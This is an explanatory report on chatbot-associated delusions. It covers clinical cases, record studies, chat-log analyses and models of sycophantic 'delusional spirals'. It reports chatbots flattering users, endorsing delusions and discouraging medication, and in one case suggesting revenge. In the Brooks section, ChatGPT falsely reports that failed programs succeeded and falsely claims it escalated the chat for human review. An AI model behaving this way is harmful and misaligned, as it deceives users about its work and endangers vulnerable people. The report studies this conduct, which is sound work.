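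Users and relatives later wrote to Østergaard about very long conversations in which odd ideas had become false convictions. Between May and June 2025, monthly views of his editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300. The rise followed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but press coverage was also growing. His follow-up that year, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), connected the new accounts with research on sycophancy. According to some theories of psychosis, people give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. A chatbot that always agrees would keep supplying evidence for the belief.

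In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard said he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but added that his opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it. He called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients and controlled experiments.

### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first such cases, a 26-year-old medical professional seen at the University of California, San Francisco. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, so ignorance of the technology does not explain her delusions.

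She began using GPT-4o after a period on call that left her 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that she could use to build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

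A psychiatric hospital admitted her several hours later. She was agitated, spoke rapidly, jumped from one idea to the next, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved completely on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after a week.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, asked it for therapy and had long conversations about their relationship. ChatGPT was now running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and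 left three days later without persistent delusions.

Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that ChatGPT had helped to form the delusions in the first episode, although the idea that her brother had left something for her to find seems to have been her own. They acknowledge that ChatGPT seems to have played a smaller role in the second episode, because those delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They think the diagnosis was either a brief psychotic disorder or mania fuelled by lack of sleep.

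### A student who thought he could protect Europe

Østergaard and colleagues posted a report in August 2026 on a case with fewer rival explanations. The patient was a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He took no medication or illegal drugs, and doctors found no physical disease. But he was under a good deal of strain. He had a master's thesis to finish, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, another close relative was dying, and a foot injury kept him from exercising regularly.

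About three months before he was admitted to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt it knew him, and began writing to it much more. Over four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe. He also thought he had found a way to predict the stock market, and that this would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed that April. ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them with events in the news and urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him.

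Eight weeks before his admission, his family first noticed that he was elated and unusually talkative. He later spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament and contacted several politicians. At the hospital he mentioned that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but the staff did not ask further. He kept writing to it from the ward, and its replies still confirmed his beliefs. He left after five days and never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Three weeks later his delusions were gone, and after seven months he was well and working full time.

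After reading the chat log, the psychiatrists settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The man is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and they fully agree. His intense use began about a month before his family saw any change, which supports this view. Lack of sleep is a weaker explanation here than in the UCSF case, because his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, though his family remembered him sleeping less at the start.

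But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood and can follow severe stress. Giving a chatbot 200 pages of diary may have been an early symptom. Years can pass between episodes of bipolar disorder, so seven good months don't rule it out.

### When drugs or illness came first

In other reports, the patient was already ill, or had another obvious reason to become ill, before the chatbot was involved. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. During that week he talked at length to GPT-4o about what he saw as a spiritual awakening. It gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him he had completed "Level 1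 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care.

Shah and Morrin think drugs are a more likely cause of the patient's illness than the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on his treatment is clearer, because it discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine and he cited its advice when he refused the medication in the emergency department.

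A chatbot also interfered with treatment in a Canadian case. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media when doctors diagnosed psychosis. Six weeks into treatment, he had hardly improved. A support worker discovered that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The team switched him to long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. They talked to him about the harm Noah's advice had done and avoided arguing about whether it was right. His delusions weakened over about three months, and he became disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him.

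Physical illness can be hard to exclude too. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, but she also had a fever, a fast pulse and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a disease affecting the brain.

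Pierre and colleagues cite a report of a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a toxic salt, at a chatbot's suggestion. Bad medical advice was enough to cause the illness, without flattery or a shared delusion.

### Larger collections of cases

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who needed hospital treatment after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. Most were men aged 18 to 45, many of them engineers, according to *San Francisco psychiatrist warns of rise in AI psychosis cases*. The number of engineers may simply reflect who lives in San Francisco. Some patients had withdrawn from other people and talked only to chatbots, for hours a day. Sakata described these patients in a social media post and in interviews, which give far less detail than a case report.

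Østergaard's group searched for cases more systematically, in the psychiatric records of a Danish region with about 1.4 million inhabitants. The records contained more than ten million notes on 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients.

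| Possible harm | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorders | 5 |
| Mania, depression, anxiety, obsessions and others | Fewer than 5 in each category |

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

The 38 patients make up 0.07% of those in the records, but this is not an estimate of how often harm occurs. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and could miss the connection even when a patient raised it, as the hospital treating the Danish student did. Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. On the other hand, a note that a patient had delusions about ChatGPT counted as possible harm, even if ChatGPT had done nothing to encourage the delusions.

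The largest collection of accounts so far comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or their relatives. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the group's website, 95 by people writing about themselves and 90 by people writing about somebody else. Clinicians judged that 102 of them clearly described delusions, but they often found it hard to tell from a short written account, and their agreement was only moderate.

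### What recurs in the reports

Grandiose delusions were the most common kind in the 102 accounts with delusions, appearing in 57% of them, while persecutory delusions appeared in 34%. The most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious (46%), followed by religious ideas (18%), mystical ideas about technology (17%) and scientific discoveries (16%). Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why grandiose delusions outnumber persecutory ones. Mania could also explain it, because it commonly produces grandiose beliefs.

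The accounts are a poor guide to how common the other features are, because what people reported depended heavily on what the website asked. Its form for relatives included a question about isolation, which appeared in 57% of all accounts. The form had no question about sleep, and only 16% of accounts mentioned lost sleep. Yet sleep loss is prominent in most of the detailed case reports. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists one such case, a 41-year-old man who had used AI for long periods at work. He was also taking anabolic or hormone supplements and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis.

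The figures for earlier mental illness are especially unreliable. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported a psychiatric diagnosis, but only 9% of accounts by relatives and friends mentioned one. The form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses, so anyone who relied on families' accounts would conclude that chatbots mostly harm people who were previously well.

Intensive use appeared in 23% of the accounts. The median length of use, where given, was 12 months, so many people had used a chatbot for a long time before the harm began. Among the 86 accounts with a date, the harm usually began between April and September 2025. GPT-4o was at its most sycophantic at the start of this period, and OpenAI had just extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. But the website began collecting these accounts in August 2025, when the subject was in the news, and people may be more likely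 to report recent harm.

The academic literature contains less clinical evidence than the number of publications suggests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review from July 2026, lists a commentary by experts as "Case 21" and another review as "Case 22".

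### Testing for a cause

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient ask whether the symptoms began after the patient took it, went away when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again. They can ask the same questions about the chatbot cases.

| Episode | What came before or alongside heavy chatbot use | What else could explain the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF patient, first | Two periods without sleep; a stimulant and an antidepressant | Antipsychotic, sleep, no stimulant |
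| UCSF patient, second | Lost sleep; both drugs resumed, antipsychotic stopped | Antipsychotic |
| Danish student | Severe stress | Time; a hospital stay with sedation |
| Man in his thirties | Several drugs, almost no sleep | No more drugs, sleep, an antipsychotic for part of the time |
| 19-year-old | Psychosis already present | Injected antipsychotic, support from other people |

The Danish student is the only one of these patients whose heavy use clearly came before any symptoms or any strong physical trigger. Even his symptoms are dated from when his family noticed a change, and mania can begin with signs that are easy to miss.

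The recoveries are no more conclusive. No patient got better after stopping the chatbot and changing nothing else. The man who had taken drugs came closest to a deliberate test, because his hospital care plan banned ChatGPT, but he was also sleeping again and taking olanzapine. The Danish student recovered without an antipsychotic, but the case report does not give the date when he stopped writing to ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether stopping made a difference.

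Only the UCSF patient relapsed after going back to a chatbot. She had also lost sleep, stopped her antipsychotic and resumed a stimulant and an antidepressant, all of which can contribute to psychosis or mania in a susceptible person. She relapsed even though the model she went back to encouraged her much less, which is some evidence that the chatbot's encouragement was not essential.

Heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom of mania that has already begun, rather than its cause. This is a serious problem for the evidence, because three of the best-documented patients had mania or something close to it.

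*Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) proposes that chatbots can worsen mania by reinforcing a person's elation, keeping pace with their racing thoughts, encouraging sexual impulses and reducing their sleep. To illustrate this, Østergaard pretended to ChatGPT that he was at least mildly manic. It helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He acknowledges that his prompts may have steered its responses. The exchange shows that ChatGPT could mirror a manic person's mood, but it does not show how this would affect a real patient.

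Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that early symptoms may lead a person to use a chatbot heavily, and that the chatbot may then make the symptoms worse. In that case, knowing which came first would not settle how much harm the chatbot did. It would be more useful to know whether taking the chatbot away shortens the episode. Hospitals could test this by restricting chatbot use for some patients, chosen at random, in addition to their ordinary care, and comparing how quickly the two groups recover.

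Researchers also need to know how many heavy users never become ill. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so many will have a first psychotic episode that has nothing to do with their chatbot use. OpenAI's weekly estimates of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania can't separate these people from cases in which a chatbot played a part. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to examine patients' chat logs for clues to whether the chatbot use or the psychosis came first, which UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls a "chicken and egg" problem.

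### Cause, trigger, amplifier or content

The most sceptical position is that chatbots only supply the subject of a delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their delusions for over a century. A patient who thought the radio was sending him messages did not become ill because of the radio. Pierre and colleagues allow that some cases may be like this, and that the press coverage could be a moral panic. But unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot responds to the user. The Danish student's chat log shows that ChatGPT took up his ideas, added to them and told him to keep them secret.

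Sakata thinks chatbots amplify existing vulnerabilities. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities," he told Slow Boring in *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. The best support for this view comes from the cases in which a chatbot discouraged treatment. Each patient was already ill, and the advice gave him a reason to refuse medicine or skip doses.

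In his original hypothesis, Østergaard went further and proposed that chatbots could trigger delusions in predisposed people who might otherwise have stayed well. The UCSF patient fits this description, with her mood disorder, lost sleep and self-described tendency to magical thinking. But a predisposition is easy to find once someone has become delusional. Pierre and colleagues' list of possible risk factors includes caffeine, recent stress and a willingness to suspend disbelief. Almost everybody has at least one of these, so the claim that only predisposed people are at risk is nearly impossible to disprove.

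The strongest claim is that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no particular vulnerability. It rests largely on the case of the Danish student, and one case with several other plausible explanations is not enough to establish it. Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025) reported growing agreement among psychiatrists, some of whom had reviewed the files of dozens of patients. But a "link" could mean that chatbots cause, trigger or amplify psychosis.

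The disagreement is partly about what the chatbot may have caused. It may have shaped a particular belief, prolonged the episode or persuaded the patient to refuse a drug, even if it played no part in starting the illness. The evidence is better for these narrower effects because a transcript can show the chatbot's reply and a clinician can see what the patient did next.

The choice between these positions also affects who should act. Pierre and colleagues suggest that teaching people more about AI might help prevent such cases. Jutla objects in *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility* that the industry encourages the behaviour users would have to learn to avoid. The UCSF case lends some support to this objection, since the patient already knew how language models work.

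### The dispute over the name

Many psychiatrists dislike the term "AI psychosis", partly because it implies that AI is the cause. Others object to the word "psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the media-reported cases his team had collected showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. He has suggested "AI-associated delusions" instead. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses "AI delusions" because this names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

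"Psychosis" can be the right word even without hallucinations, because the DSM-5 allows doctors to diagnose some psychotic disorders from delusions alone. The patients whom doctors have examined also had other symptoms. The UCSF patient was disorganised, two of the men had racing thoughts, and the girl in London heard voices. Journalists and relatives may notice a strange belief and miss these other signs. For several of these patients, "mania" would be at least as accurate as "psychosis", and that diagnosis would call for different long-term treatment.

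Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, consider whether AI-associated psychosis should become a separate diagnosis. In favour, they argue that a recognised name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, help researchers count cases and put pressure on companies. They also think that developing a delusion jointly with a machine may be new. The nearest precedent is *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on the delusions of another.

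However, existing diagnoses may already cover the cases, with chatbot use recorded as a contributing stress. The public also applies "AI psychosis" to mania without delusions and to emotional dependence, so the term could hide the differences between these problems. Au Yeung and colleagues add that people may reinterpret their experiences once they have heard the term. Six months after leaving hospital, the Danish student contacted a journalist about ChatGPT's role, having read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions. The article may have influenced how he explained his illness, although he had mentioned ChatGPT to the doctors when he arrived.

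Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that, whatever name the profession adopts for these cases, doctors assessing new psychosis or mania always ask which chatbots the patient uses, how much and at what hours, whether the patient thinks the AI is conscious, and what happens when the patient goes without the chatbot. With the patient's consent, the doctor could also read the conversations. If the Danish patient's doctors had done so, they would have seen that ChatGPT was still confirming his delusions while he was on the ward.

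## Chat logs of delusional spirals and a model of how they form

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026 by a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had developed delusional beliefs while using a chatbot. Such logs record the crucial conversations, which have usually taken place before a psychiatrist meets the patient.

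### How the team found and labelled the messages

Some participants answered a survey that the team publicised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project or from journalists who had covered their stories. The team kept only readable English logs that showed signs of delusions. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and sentient AI was a theme in the logs of nine. One participant died by suicide.

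The logs range from 125 to 121,415 messages, and two people's logs contain almost half of all the messages. Where the log recorded the model, 81% of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% from chats with GPT-5.

After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

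Members of the team then labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority, and 0.61 among the people.

Gemini's mistakes were mostly false positives. Among 280 messages picked at random, it found the code being checked in 49, while the human majority found it in 25. The study's rates may therefore be too high, by an amount that varies by code.

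### What the chatbots wrote

The table gives the average rate across participants, so the longest logs do not dominate. The last column shows how many of Gemini's positive labels people confirmed in the check.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought up awakening, consciousness or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
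| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance is poorly supported. People confirmed fewer than a third of Gemini's labels, and they agreed with each other on this code only slightly more than chance would predict. The figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

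The team also reports that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but it counted summaries of the user's words as sycophancy. A good counsellor also summarises what people say, so this category is broader than flattery or unwarranted agreement.

The study has no comparison group. The team chose people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions, so delusions were bound to be common in the sample. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write software might also receive praise in 65% of replies. To find out which behaviours are unusual, researchers would need to apply the same codes to the chat logs of heavy users who stayed well.

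### Romance, sentience, suicide and violence

When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were 7.4 times their usual level, and the odds that it would claim to be sentient were 3.9 times their usual level. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds that it would claim to be sentient were 2.3 times their usual level. These comparisons do not show that the user's message prompted the reply, because romantic messages cluster in particular conversations and the chatbot may already have been playing a lover.

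Conversations also lasted more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed sentience. The difference was larger after romantic messages, and the cause is unclear in both cases.

Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressed thoughts of violence towards others. Only three participants had sent five or more of the messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two had sent five or more of the violent ones, so the following rates describe very few people.

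After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. In 9.9% of cases it encouraged or assisted self-harm. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent messages. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, a third in one place and 17% in another. When people checked Gemini's labels, they confirmed only three of ten for encouraging self-harm and three of ten for encouraging violence, so the figures for harmful replies are uncertain.

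One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

### How Allan Brooks became convinced

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, gave his entire ChatGPT history to the New York Times, so his delusional spiral is unusually well documented. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation, he had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

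The conversation started on 6 May, when Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic HH update a week earlier, so that update cannot explain what followed.

When the conversation moved on to physics, Brooks remarked that existing ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considered this the point where ChatGPT switched from explaining things accurately to flattering him. ChatGPT later called his vague idea about numbers and time "revolutionary".

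Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," ChatGPT replied, in an exchange that Futurism also quotes. It listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

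Brooks and ChatGPT called the theory "chronoarithmics", and after five days Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. When he wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to test the theory on encryption. The programs made little progress, so it falsely reported success. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded, but Brooks lacked the training to see what was wrong.

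The false result suggested that he could break the encryption that protects payments, so he wrote to warn security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT treated the silence from everyone else as further evidence for the theory, telling him that people were silent because his findings were so serious and that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable".

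By then Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping less and using more cannabis. He still had friends to talk to, but they were excited too, and his best friend had written, "You might be onto something!"

Brooks eventually began to doubt the theory because the experts still had not replied. ChatGPT kept telling him that the work was sound, so he described it to Gemini, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that the theory was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it said that the discovery was not real.

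Gemini probably answered as it did largely because it was given the whole story at once. When the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

After its admission, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, found this claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. Adler also said that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could have detected the excessive validation, but that the company had not connected them to its other safeguards. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the harm and received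 mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without such problems, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. He also gave up his belief in the face of contrary evidence, which suggests an overvalued idea rather than a delusion.

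### How agreement can convince a careful person

A person does not have to be ill or foolish to become convinced in this way. Suppose a woman thinks the odds that her idea is right are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. She asks a chatbot about it repeatedly and assumes that each confirmation is twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, then tells her to double the odds every time:

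odds after n confirmations = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

Five confirmations raise her odds to 32 to 99, or 24%. Ten raise them to 1,024 to 99, or 91%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is more likely to agree when the idea is true. If it would have confirmed anything, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be at 1%.

A user who allows for some flattery may still be misled. If she assumes that the chatbot confirms every true idea and 90% of false ones, ten confirmations raise her confidence in an idea to only about 3%, but fifty raise it to 66%. She is also wrong to count fifty answers from one chatbot as separate pieces of evidence, since whatever made it agree the first time will probably make it agree again.

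### A model of the conversation

In this sum the chatbot always says the same thing. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a conversation in which its replies depend on what the user has just said. Their user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the correct answer is "safe", and she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

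1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
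4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule.

The update multiplies her odds by a ratio that depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its reports:

new odds of "dangerous" = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe)

A naive user believes that the chatbot always picks what to report at random. Each alarming report therefore multiplies her odds that the false claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of the false claim. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes this certain within 100 rounds.

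An impartial chatbot rarely causes a delusional spiral. The chance that misleading reports ever outnumber accurate ones by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were significantly more common at 0.1 than at 0, and they kept increasing until half the conversations ended in one at π = 1. At that level the chatbot invents support for whatever the user says, so she tends to end up believing her first opinion, which was chosen by chance.

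Invented evidence is harmful even without flattery. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level above zero. The sycophantic chatbot caused more because its replies make the user more likely to repeat the opinion that it will support next.

### Why truthful chatbots and warnings are not enough

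An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence. In the model this reduces spirals but does not eliminate them, because the chatbot can still choose which truth to tell. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. Each piece of evidence has only a 40% chance of being alarming, but the chatbot has at least one alarming piece to report unless both are reassuring, and the chance of that is

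1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The naive user therefore hears true but alarming news 64% of the time and treats it as a random sample. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only one reply in ten, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

Another remedy is to warn users that the chatbot may flatter them. The warned user in the model doesn't know how often it does this, so she has to estimate that rate, π, as well as the answer to her question. Spirals became much rarer, but if the chatbot could invent evidence, sycophancy still increased them significantly when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she noticed how often it agreed with her and stopped trusting it. A truthful but selective chatbot misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

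The effect on warned users is small, however. If a user starts undecided and understands how the chatbot might behave, her chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood has a mathematical limit of about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The paper's large effects occur when the user has a mistaken view of the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when so many people use chatbots.

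Real users may also benefit less from a warning than an ideal reasoner would. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he carried on. On the other hand, the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, while most people can ask somebody else. She also starts out undecided, while few people would begin by giving even odds that they had broken the world's encryption. Starting her closer to the truth makes spirals rarer at every level of sycophancy, but more sycophancy still makes them more common.

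### A chatbot that changes with the user

The chatbot in this model follows the same rule in every round. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a real chatbot's behavior also changes during a conversation, because its replies depend on what has been said so far. A user who grows more paranoid therefore gets more paranoid replies, which strengthen the user's fears. They compare this loop to the way two people can come to share a delusion.

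Users also contribute to the loop through confirmation bias and, if they have psychosis, a tendency to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Someone who is lonely or socially anxious may prefer the chatbot to friends who might disagree, and so lose a chance to test the belief.

To try out the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played the chatbot, and the other played a worried employee whose colleagues had gone to lunch without inviting him. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each additional point of paranoia in the user's message predicted a rise of 0.45 points in the chatbot's next message, and each additional point in the chatbot's message predicted a rise of 0.37 points in the user's next message.

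The simulation is weak evidence about real people because a language model played the user. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, from inquisitive to paranoid, that they thought might develop over a long exchange, so they built in part of the drift they meant to illustrate. They acknowledge that much of their account is speculative and that nobody knows how common such loops are.

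### Testing the explanations against the logs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for these loops in the real conversations of the same 19 people. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, with an effect that fades over time. If another such message arrives before the effect has faded, the two effects add up. The model measures four influences separately.

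| Influence | Time for the effect of one message to halve | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 turns | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 turns | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 turns | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 turns | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest on average. One reason is that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs, so the chatbot had more delusional messages of its own to build on.

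The model fitted the logs much better than a version in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions, but doesn't prove it wrong. The model shows that one kind of message tends to come before another, and a sleepless night or a frightening event could cause both. Gemini also saw the three previous messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional context may have made it more likely to label the next message delusional, which would look like influence.

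If the pattern is real, it fits Dohnány and colleagues' account better than Chandra and colleagues' model. In that model, the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it would support the user's doubts as readily as the user's theory. Brooks expressed doubt more than 50 times, and ChatGPT defended the theory each time. It may have treated his questions as requests for reassurance, which would still be sycophancy. But Toner compared chatbots to improvising actors who stay in the scene, which agrees with Mehta and colleagues' finding about the chatbot's consistency with itself.

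Sycophancy could still start the process. ChatGPT's first "incredibly insightful" may have been simple flattery, and its later replies may have followed from it. The model of the ideal user is also right on an important point, since ChatGPT invented evidence for Brooks and he believed the tests were real.

The logs cannot show why these 19 people spiralled when others who received similar praise did not. Mehta and colleagues used the same participants as the first study, so their results also describe only people who came to harm.

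Companies can test the chatbot's part in a spiral without putting anyone at risk. Most existing tests check how a chatbot responds to a simulated user with delusions. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether it can recover after endorsing a delusion, for example by replaying real conversations. Adler suggests encouraging users to end long sessions and start new ones, which would remove the earlier text that the chatbot's replies tend to stay consistent with. A fresh start may also require turning off ChatGPT's memory.

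## OpenAI's count of users in distress

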